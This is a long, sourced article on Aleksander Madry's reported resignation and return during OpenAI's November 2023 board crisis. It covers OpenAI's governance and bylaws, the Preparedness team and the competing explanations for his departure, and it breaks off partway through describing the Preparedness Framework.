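# Aleksander Madry and the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

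## OpenAI's board, its Preparedness team and Madry's role before 17 November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's new team for assessing catastrophic risks from AI, reportedly resigned that night along with two other researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor. All three returned when Altman did a few days later. People still discuss the episode because many observers saw the removal as a conflict between caution and commercial speed, yet the head of the risk team left within hours of Altman.

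### The nonprofit board and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding papers are public because it had to file them with California's Attorney General, as attachments to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicates the organisation's property to its charitable purposes and bars any director or other private person from profiting from it.

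It is hard for a nonprofit to raise billions of dollars, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company beneath its nonprofit. Investors in the company could earn a return only up to a fixed limit. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit's board would control the company, and that the company's primary fiduciary obligation (its legal duty of loyalty) would be to the aims of the OpenAI Charter. The Charter is OpenAI's published statement of its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a human mind can do, benefits all of humanity.

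Investors therefore gained no control over the board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*, but it could not vote out directors the way shareholders normally can (Fortune, 2023). *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal commentary, stresses that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. OpenAI later objected, in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, that the board could not directly weigh what the company's funders wanted. It has since replaced this structure with two bodies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

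The nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) came from outside. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that Sutskever and the three outsiders acted together against Altman. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders needed at least one co-founder to join them.

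(When OpenAI (2023) announced the removal, it described the majority of its board as independent. This was true of the four directors who remained. Before the removal the split had been three and three.)

The bylaws made it fairly easy for four directors to act without warning the other two. The January 2016 version, which OpenAI filed with the registration form, makes the directors the nonprofit's only "members", a position a little like that of shareholders. Only the members can remove a director, and they need no cause. They also need no meeting, vote or prior notice if enough of them sign a written consent. The number of signatures required is the number of votes that would pass the motion at a meeting with every member present, which is four if there are six members.

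Removing a director and dismissing the chief executive are separate acts under the bylaws, though short summaries of the affair tend to conflate them. The board can dismiss the nonprofit's officers without cause, but the directors must then act as a board rather than as members, under stricter rules. They need either a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice to every director or the written consent of every director, and Altman was very unlikely to sign. However, four members could first remove the other two directors by written consent. The four would then be the entire board and could approve other decisions by unanimous written consent, including the appointment of a new chief executive. This is an interpretation of what the bylaws allowed, not an account of what the four directors did.

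The 2016 text may also no longer have been wholly in force. It permits no more than seven directors, but OpenAI had nine at the start of 2023, before three left, so at least that clause had presumably been amended. Just after the removal, The Economist still cited the January 2016 bylaws for the majority's power to add and remove directors.

### Madry and the Preparedness team

Madry (Mądry in Polish) was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The technology news site DIGIT reported in autumn 2023 that he directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, was on leave from it, and had worked full-time at OpenAI for about six months, according to LinkedIn. That fits the May 2023 date in The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023).

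Other researchers knew Madry best for work on adversarial inputs, which are images or other data altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them badly wrong. In 2017 Madry and four MIT colleagues proposed a defence that treats training as a contest between an attacker and the model. For each training example, the method searches for the alteration, within a fixed size limit, that most damages the model's answer. It then adjusts the model to do better on the altered examples, and the two steps repeat. The aim is a model that performs well against someone trying to break it, which can be very different from performing well on average. Madry's subsequent job at OpenAI centred on a similar question, except that the attacker would be using the model to harm other people.

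OpenAI announced the Preparedness team on 25 October 2023, by the date in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI builds new team to check AI risks*. The timing owed something to the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to hold, since the announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, presents the team alongside the company's contributions to the summit. With Madry in charge, the team was to test "frontier" models, those more capable than anything yet in existence, and to forecast and protect against catastrophic risks in four areas:

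- individualised persuasion, where a model tailors its influence to a particular person;
- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model copies itself and keeps itself running without human help.

OpenAI also wanted to know what a thief could do with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could run the model.

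The team was also to write a Risk-Informed Development Policy, setting out how OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities, what protective actions it would take, and what governance structure would provide "accountability and oversight" throughout the process. In *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an OpenAI employee described the policy as OpenAI's version of a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), a developer's commitment to tie the building of stronger models to matching safety measures. OpenAI published the policy in December as the Preparedness Framework.

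On 17 November the team had been public for 23 days and was very small. The forum post names two early members besides Madry, Tejal and Kevin, and DIGIT found two open positions, for a research engineer and a researcher on national security threats. OpenAI was also recruiting through a competition that offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten people who thought of the best unexpected ways to misuse them.

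OpenAI's preparedness work was still unfinished just after the crisis. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, written for a US Senate forum on 6 December, said OpenAI was "currently developing" the framework and still creating the internal advisory body on safety decisions. In a talk that month, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) was still introducing "a new team I'm building". So when Madry left on the night of 17 November, he left behind only a plan, a few colleagues and some job adverts. The head of Preparedness had no published policy to enforce, and the advisory body that would later receive the team's findings was not yet in place.

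Nobody seems to have said publicly whom Madry reported to. The best clue is OpenAI's announcement of Altman's removal, which described Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and new interim chief executive, as someone who "already leads the company's research, product, and safety functions". If Preparedness was one of those safety functions, Madry reported to Altman through Murati, perhaps with another manager in between. That seems likely, but it is a guess based on one phrase, and a new team under a senior hire could have had its own arrangement.

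Everyone at OpenAI ultimately worked under the nonprofit board, because the nonprofit controlled the company. But the October announcement did not mention the board or promise that Madry's findings would reach it. Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could have created a suitable channel by setting up an advisory committee, which could include people who were not directors and could make recommendations to the board but not decide on its behalf. OpenAI did not announce such a committee for Preparedness. Madry's team had yet to finish the policy that would cover who would hear about a dangerous result and who could act on it.

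### The other safety teams

Preparedness was one of at least three teams at OpenAI that worked on safety. In the December talk, Madry said that Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, while Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness covered the remaining risks, which he summed up as "bad people doing bad things with AI".

The difference between Safety Systems and Preparedness seems to have been mostly one of time. Safety Systems protected the products people were already using, while Preparedness was supposed to track how much a malicious person could do with AI as the models improved, and to warn in advance when that would become dangerous. Preparedness also overlapped with Superalignment, because its list of risks included autonomous replication from the start, and a model could copy itself across the internet without a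 malicious person directing it. In its paper for the British summit, OpenAI had already assigned the misuse of frontier models to Preparedness and treated aligning superintelligence as a separate problem, so Madry did not invent this division after the crisis.

The Superalignment team was a few months older than Preparedness and much more ambitious. OpenAI launched it on 5 July 2023, with Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, as co-leaders. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the team's task as working out, within four years, how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The plan was to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, check that it could be trusted, and then have it do much of the remaining work with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then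 to this effort, spread over the four years. The October announcement of Preparedness contains no comparable pledge.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the pledged 20%. One said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. All the sources were anonymous, but they agreed about the shortfall. Preparedness had less in writing, and even a public, numerical commitment with the chief scientist's name attached did not guarantee that a safety team at OpenAI would get what it had been promised.

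Sutskever, who co-led Superalignment with Leike, sat on the nonprofit board. Neither Leike nor Madry, who led Preparedness, had a vote on it. As chief scientist Sutskever worked for Altman, but as a director he was one of the six people who could dismiss Altman. Two days after Altman's removal, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote an email describing a board member "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam". The email's opening lines appear in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026).

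A leader of one OpenAI safety team helped to remove Altman. The leader of another resigned the same night, and the New York Times report in Deccan Herald described him as one of Altman's allies. So the crisis did not divide OpenAI's safety staff from its product staff.

Pachocki and Sidor, who resigned with Madry, did not work on safety teams. Pachocki was director of research. He had been at OpenAI since 2017, and the company credits him with leading the development of GPT-4. Two unnamed people in the Deccan Herald report said that in the weeks before the crisis he had risen from a post below Sutskever to one alongside him. Sidor was a researcher who had been at the company for seven years, according to The Information, which broke the news of the resignations. All three were Polish, and Polskie Radio's *Key Polish AI researchers leave OpenAI amidst leadership shake-up* (2023) covered them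 as a group for that reason. Madry had been at OpenAI for six months, while Pachocki and Sidor had worked with Brockman years earlier on a bot that played the video game Dota 2, as The Verge noted.

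## The resignations, the Microsoft offer and the return, 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman at about noon on Friday 17 November, and by late the following Tuesday he had an agreement to return. In between, Madry resigned, according to unnamed people, and Brockman then publicly listed him as a leader of a new research group at Microsoft. Altman later publicly told OpenAI's staff that Madry had rejoined.

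### Friday: the removal and the resignations

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's article in The Verge on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. That night Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him, and shortly afterwards told Brockman in a separate call that he had been removed from the board. Brockman posted this account of the calls on X that evening, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*.

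The directors announced that Brockman would give up the chair but stay on as president, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman instead told staff, "based on today's news, i quit". Bloomberg's story about his departure, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023), is timestamped 5:22 pm San Francisco time, so he quit within about five hours of Altman's removal.

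Madry, Pachocki and Sidor followed that Friday night. Jon Victor and Amir Efrati of The Information, citing "several people with knowledge of the situation", reported that the three "told associates they had resigned". This does not show that any of them sent a resignation to Murati, the board or the personnel department. They may well have done so, but they could also have told associates they had quit without filing anything.

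Many other outlets carried the news, but they add little evidence because most repeated the same report. Business Insider's *3 senior OpenAI researchers resign* (2023) credits The Information, and Polskie Radio got the news from the Polish press agency PAP, which was quoting The Information. The wording also became stronger as the story spread. In a summary that weekend, The Verge (2023) wrote that the three "reportedly quit in protest", which adds a motive to what they had reportedly told associates. By Monday, Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) had dropped the "reportedly" and stated without a source that all three had resigned on Friday.

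The Information's report is still very probably right. It appeared quickly and drew on several sources, nobody involved seems to have denied it, and Brockman and Altman later made public statements consistent with it.

The three also had ties that predated their time together at OpenAI. Pachocki and Sidor went to the same high school in Poland. Madry now hosts the podcast Before AGI (PodcastAI, *Before AGI*) and had both of them on as guests in July 2025. In that episode, Madry recalled Pachocki coming to his office about eight years earlier to announce that it was time to do AI (Before AGI, *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, 2025). Pachocki had two job offers, one of them from OpenAI, and wanted advice on which to take. Madry also remembered visiting OpenAI in its early days and seeing the Dota bot. So it is quite possible that the three discussed resigning and decided together, though no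 one has reported how they reached the decision.

### The weekend: talks fail and Shear becomes chief executive

By Saturday OpenAI was trying to get Altman back, according to The Verge's sources. Altman wanted the directors who had fired him to resign, among other conditions. They agreed in principle to step down and let him return, but missed that day's deadline. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was optimistic about bringing back Altman, Brockman and other employees. A deal for Altman would probably have let the three researchers return too.

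On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, that they stalled over who should sit on the board and what its role should be.

Texts between Altman and Murati, which became exhibits in the Musk case, show how the talks then collapsed. The two exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was looking for a configuration the other directors would accept. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that this didn't work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". When Altman asked which way things were going, Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors wanted someone other than Murati as the new chief executive that night. They chose Emmett Shear, the former chief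 executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

### Microsoft's offer

At 11:53 pm on Sunday in San Francisco, Nadella (2023) posted that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team. He did not name the colleagues, but Brockman soon did in a post that CMSWire reproduces. Under the words "Initial leadership (more soon)", Brockman listed the X accounts of Pachocki, Sidor, Madry, Altman and himself.

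This seems to be the first time anyone had publicly tied Madry to Altman's side under their own name. Brockman did not mention a resignation, and Madry could have been on his list without resigning, since hundreds of people still employed at OpenAI soon threatened to move to Microsoft. But the only researchers on the list were the three whose departures The Information had reported. Brockman presumably had their agreement before announcing their next jobs, though neither Madry's acceptance nor any terms for him are public.

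The offer came about two days after the resignations. On Friday Microsoft was still publicly backing the new arrangement at OpenAI, and told the Associated Press that it "remains committed to Mira and their team". Nadella and Altman could have discussed a fallback in private before Sunday, but there is no evidence that the three researchers had an offer from Microsoft when they resigned. (Madry was on leave from his professorship at MIT, so he may have had less to lose than the others.)

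It is very unlikely that anyone started work in the new group. The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported on Monday that the move "isn't a done deal" and that Altman and Brockman were still willing to return to OpenAI. Neowin's *Believe it or not, Sam Altman might actually return to OpenAI* (2023), relaying The Verge, reported that the hiring was in a "holding pattern". Altman later said Microsoft had been ready to take everyone in if "our primary goal" failed. The agreement at OpenAI made the plan unnecessary after about two days.

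### The staff letter

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. The usual figure is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97%. Other counts differ slightly, probably because people kept signing. Kelly gives 738 of 770 in *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*, and Field gives more than 750.

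Some version of the letter existed before Monday's publication, because Altman had asked Murati by text whether it was time to send it. She thought it "wouldn't matter". The final text must date from after Shear's appointment and Microsoft's offer, since the signatories complained that the board had replaced Murati, and they threatened to join the new Microsoft group. They therefore had other jobs available and the support of hundreds of colleagues, which Madry, Pachocki and Sidor did not have when they resigned on Friday night.

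Murati's name came first on the letter and Sutskever's was close behind, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever also posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. This left D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as the only directors still holding out, and The Verge calculated that two of them would have to change their minds for Altman to return. Murati was worried about losing staff to competitors, so she asked Nadella that morning for a public show of support for the whole team. She said it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", presumably Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

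It is not known whether Madry signed the letter. The 97% figure does not show that he probably did, because it covers people who still worked at OpenAI and could threaten to leave. If Madry had already resigned, he could not make that threat and may not have been counted among the 770. Brockman's list is clearer evidence of his support for Altman's side than his signature would be.

### The return and its terms

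Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*). The first members of the new board were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats.

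The change became formal eight days later, on 29 November, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. Toner (2023) posted that evening, San Francisco time, that she had "officially resigned" that day. In messages to staff that OpenAI published, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that a board committee would oversee an independent review of what had happened. The committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale for the review. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review had covered more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. The board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board.

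Altman's message to staff also contains the best evidence that Madry resigned and returned. Altman wrote that "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" were exceptional talents and that he was happy "they have rejoined", which implies that they had left. He was in a position to know and wrote under his own name, and OpenAI published the message, so the resignations are hard to dismiss as a rumour.

Altman also wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee". He most likely meant that everyone who had left was back. But the phrase would also fit if OpenAI had never processed the resignations, in which case the three might have withdrawn them. OpenAI has not said whether it rehired them or treated them as employees throughout.

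The date of their return is also uncertain. It most likely dates from the agreement of 21 November, and all three were back by 29 November, when Altman sent his message. A week later, Madry described OpenAI's preparedness work to a US Senate forum.

| Claim | Source | Named or unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Madry, Pachocki and Sidor resigned on Friday night | The Information | Unnamed: "several people" |
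| They resigned "in protest" | The Verge, in a summary | No source given for the motive |
| Madry was to help lead the Microsoft group | Brockman's post, in CMSWire | Named: Brockman |
| Madry left OpenAI and came back | Message from Altman, in Altman and Taylor | Named: Altman |
| Madry was back by 29 November | Altman's message, with the date from Metz | Named: Altman; exact day unknown |
| OpenAI formally processed the resignations | None | Unknown |
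| Madry or anyone else began work at Microsoft | None | Unknown, but very unlikely |
| Madry signed the staff letter | None | Unknown |

No statement by Madry from those five days seems to have surfaced. He appears to have raised the subject on his podcast in 2025, when he asked Pachocki and Sidor, "Where were you and how did you feel?"

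## What Madry's resignation says about the dispute between Altman and the board

Madry does not seem to have explained publicly why he resigned, but others have offered explanations. One is that Madry, who was in charge of assessing catastrophic risk, rejected the board's decision, which would count against describing the crisis as a conflict between safety and commerce. Another is that he left out of loyalty to colleagues, in which case we can infer little about safety from his resignation. The Information treated the departures as a sign of an older split over safety inside OpenAI. More than one of these explanations could be true, since he could have left out of loyalty and also thought the board was wrong.

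### The case for each explanation

When the news broke, a commenter on a forum about AI risk pointed out that one of the three people who had quit led the team responsible for preventing dangers such as self-replication. The commenter drew no conclusion from this. But if the directors had removed Altman to make OpenAI more cautious, the Preparedness team should have gained from it. Madry was well placed to see that, and he quit within hours. So either the removal was not about caution, or Madry thought it was a bad way to make OpenAI more cautious.

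Another commenter replied, from memory, that Madry had "only just started". This weakens the argument quite a lot, because Madry had been at OpenAI for about six months, whereas the directors' complaints about Altman went back years. Leading Preparedness also required expertise in testing models, which is different from knowing whether the chief executive was honest with the board.

Madry could have resigned out of loyalty without having any view about safety. The New York Times counted him among Altman's allies during the crisis, and The Information called him a "onetime ally" in 2024. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman testified that several other people quit with him and that they started planning a new company, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. They designed the backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house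 the morning after the firing, according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast interview. Neither account names Madry, but he, Pachocki and Sidor are the obvious candidates for those who quit with Brockman.

Madry had been at OpenAI too briefly to owe Altman very much, but he had known Pachocki for years. Pachocki had his own reason to dislike Altman's removal. Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman, had reportedly threatened to quit over Pachocki's recent promotion to his level. It would have been natural for Madry to side with Pachocki because they had known each other for years, though nobody has reported that as his reason.

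The third explanation comes from The Information's story on the resignations, which linked them to "long-simmering divisions" over AI safety practices. In the same sentence, The Information also called the departures a sign of "immense disappointment" among some employees, which fits loyalty just as well. The reporters did not say which side Madry was on. The next day in the Washington Post, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma described a similar rift, in which some employees saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission.

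The best version of this explanation is that people at OpenAI disagreed about what safe practice was. In his Senate statement after the crisis, Madry gave much of the credit for OpenAI's understanding of safety to "iterative deployment", carefully releasing successively stronger systems and learning from how people use them. In a talk that December, he argued that OpenAI would never think of some dangers by "just sitting in the room". Toner, by contrast, had co-written a paper in October that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic's, which had held back its own chatbot. Someone with Madry's view could think that a more cautious board would make OpenAI less safe. However, he was presenting company policy in both the statement and the talk, and he did not connect that policy to his resignation.

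### The board's reasons

When the directors fired Altman, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, and they gave no examples. Their statement is compatible with all three explanations, because a chief executive could mislead a board about safety, money or anything else.

The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that neither malfeasance nor the company's safety practices had caused the decision (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*). Shear also denied that a disagreement about safety was the reason. If they were right, Madry could object to the removal without objecting to caution, which weakens the case for seeing the dispute as simply safety versus commerce. But neither man had taken part in the decision, and Lightcap was soon pressing for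 a new board.

Toner had taken part, and in December 2023 she agreed with them. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that she told the Wall Street Journal the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety. On X she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Her account is stronger evidence than the memo, though she had some reason to play down safety. The investor Vinod Khosla had publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement whose members often urge caution about advanced AI.

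Toner's later account makes it harder to separate trust from safety. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

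McCauley was more specific in her deposition for the Musk case, which Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, excerpted. A lawyer listed six incidents and McCauley confirmed that each had contributed to the decision. Four were about safety oversight:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the safety board, a committee that reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
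- He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
- He claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, did not need that review.

The other two were the unannounced release of ChatGPT and Altman's claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley considered a misrepresentation.

The dispute over a safety expert had gone on for some time. OpenAI had considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who all research AI risk. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds instead, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock.

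Toner and McCauley's complaint was that they could not supervise safety if they could not believe what Altman told them about it, not that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. This is consistent with Toner's statement that the firing was about trust, but it also means that safety was one of the main things they did not trust him on. Their evidence supports the explanation based on a split over safety practice, at least as an account of the board's side, but it does not show that Madry was part of that split.

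Sutskever had been collecting evidence too. He testified that he spent a year on it and that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of roughly 70 pages, which Sutskever and others had compiled from internal messages and documents. It alleged that Altman had misled executives and directors, particularly about safety. The dossier may be the memo plus other material. These allegations again point to a split over safety, but also to a feud among executives in which Pachocki's friends would have had an obvious side.

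The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, reached the milder conclusion in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That leaves open whether the directors were entitled to remove him. OpenAI's summary of the review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety, which supports those who reject the safety-versus-commerce story. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers interviewed former directors, executives and advisers. But according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation, the review never produced a written report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the incidents that McCauley listed.

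### Testimony at the Musk trial

The trial in spring 2026 put many of the people involved under oath. It ended with the judge dismissing Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict did not settle why the board fired Altman. Press coverage of the testimony does not seem to mention Madry, the Preparedness team or Pachocki's promotion. (The case file runs to thousands of pages, so they may well appear somewhere in it.)

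Murati supported part of the directors' account. Futurism reported that she testified Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. This is presumably the GPT-4 Turbo incident. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner said the safety board's own methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So there was a split over safety practice, and it concerned the quality of the checks as well as Altman's honesty.

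But Murati also wanted Altman back. She said that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI had been at risk of falling apart. Sutskever still thought that Altman's conduct had been an obstacle to building safe AI, but he criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Murati and Sutskever had both documented Altman's behaviour, and both eventually supported his return. Madry could likewise have opposed the removal while agreeing with much of the case against Altman, if he knew about it.

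Rosie Campbell, who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, is an even clearer example. She told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She also did not advocate OpenAI's commercial strategy. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the huge computing power OpenAI got through its Microsoft deals was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Supporting Altman that week was therefore compatible with putting safety ahead of commerce. However, Campbell's reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to Madry, because he quit before Microsoft made its offer.

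### What Madry could have known on Friday night

Most of the evidence above became public months or years after Madry resigned. On Friday night he had only the board's announcement and whatever colleagues could tell him, which was probably little. Brockman testified that the directors gave him no reason in the eight-minute call about his removal from the board. Nadella said in court that he "never got clarity" on the lack of candour. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting that they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Madry is unlikely to have had an explanation if OpenAI's top managers had to issue an ultimatum to get one.

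Madry could have known about some of the incidents from his own work. ChatGPT came out about six months before he joined OpenAI, and the India test probably also happened before he joined, but he was running Preparedness when OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Murati knew about the claim that GPT-4 Turbo could skip review, and Madry may have worked under her, but there is no evidence that she told him.

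The main problem with treating Madry's resignation as an expert's verdict is that he could hardly have weighed and rejected the directors' complaints about safety reviews. The directors had not made those complaints public or, it seems, explained them to staff. Madry could still judge that firing the chief executive without warning or explanation was reckless, as many people at OpenAI did.

Nothing suggests that the directors consulted Madry or his team before firing Altman. They are known to have received evidence from Sutskever, Murati and a few other senior leaders. Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors because he was discussing the matter with them. The directors were keeping the plan secret, and a team announced only in late October could have told them little about events from 2022. Still, if they had been acting on fear of a particular model, Madry, as head of Preparedness,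 would have been an obvious person to ask. The apparent lack of contact fits Toner's denial that a technical advance had frightened them. It also means they did not have the support of the person responsible for catastrophic risk, and may not have known whether he would give it.

Madry resigned before the staff letter, Shear's appointment and the failure of talks over Altman's return, so these could not have been his motives. He did follow Brockman, who had quit that afternoon, and he may have heard about plans for a new company, although the planning at Altman's house took place the next morning. A decision made in a few hours, with little information and together with two old acquaintances, looks more like loyalty or anger at the board's methods than a considered position on AI safety. Of these three explanations, loyalty is the best supported, but the evidence is circumstantial.

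### What Madry said afterwards

Madry had several chances to discuss the crisis in December 2023, but his Senate statement does not mention it. He came closest in the talk that month, when he said in an aside, "I don't know what you read in the newspapers - we don't have AGI". Press reports had linked Altman's firing to a supposed breakthrough called Q*, so he may have been joking about those reports. If so, the remark slightly supports the view that the board was not reacting to a dangerous discovery.

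When OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework on 18 December, Madry spoke to at least three news organisations. In Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), he said of measuring risk that "we really need to have science". Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* doesn't mention his resignation, but in that interview he presented a policy that allowed the board to reverse management's decisions about releasing models. He is therefore unlikely to have quit because he objected to directors having any power over safety.

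Only the Washington Post, in an interview that the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted as *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, noted that Madry had quit and come back. Madry said he believed that OpenAI's board took the risks of AI seriously despite the "turbulence". Of the four directors, only D'Angelo was still on the board by then, so Madry was mostly judging the others' replacements. He also said he had realised that, if he wanted to shape AI's effect on society, he might as well go to "a company that is actually doing it". That sounds like his reason for joining OpenAI, and it might also explain why he returned, but the article does not connect it to his leaving.

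If Madry has explained his resignation to the Polish press, the interview is not easy to find. Polskie Radio reported the resignations without giving a motive.

In the Post, Madry called it "extremely simplistic" to frame the debate over AI as one between people who want to speed it up and people who want to slow it down, because AI has large benefits but someone has to do the work of securing them and avoiding the harms. Of his own statements, this comes closest to supporting a rejection of the safety-versus-commerce story. But he was talking about the wider debate over AI, a month after the crisis and as an employee of the company that had just reinstated Altman, so the comment is weak evidence of what he thought on the night he quit.

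## Whether the head of Preparedness answered to management or to the board

One view is that the job Madry left that night was part of management, because executives hired the head of Preparedness, could move that person elsewhere, and treated the findings as advice. Another view is that the post was a check on management, because the nonprofit board had the last word at OpenAI and needed someone to tell it when a model was dangerous. A post can be some of both, like that of internal auditors at many companies, who work alongside management but also report to the board.

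### Madry's formal power on 17 November 2023

Madry had no known formal power over OpenAI's models on the night he quit. He could test them, warn people and ask for changes, but his team's policy was still unfinished, and no published rule let the team block a release. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether he sat on the safety board that reviewed models.

The head of Preparedness therefore answered more to management than to the board at that point, mostly by default. Madry was apparently free to write to the directors, but they didn't have to read what he sent. The strongest action he could take was to resign, as any employee could.

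### How the December 2023 framework worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published a month after the crisis, was the company's first public account of who would decide what. It defines four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four categories, which closely match the areas the team was set up to study. The Preparedness team scores each model before and after OpenAI adds safeguards. For the score without safeguards, the team tries to produce the most dangerous version it can, for example by training the model for a specific misuse. OpenAI may release a model only if its score with safeguards is medium or lower, and may develop it further only if that score is high or lower.

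Suppose a newly trained model scores high for persuasion, which means that it is about as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent". This is one of OpenAI's own worked examples, and it goes as follows:

1. The Preparedness team records the score and puts its evidence in a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, management and the board. If a danger is developing quickly, the team can ask the group for an urgent review.
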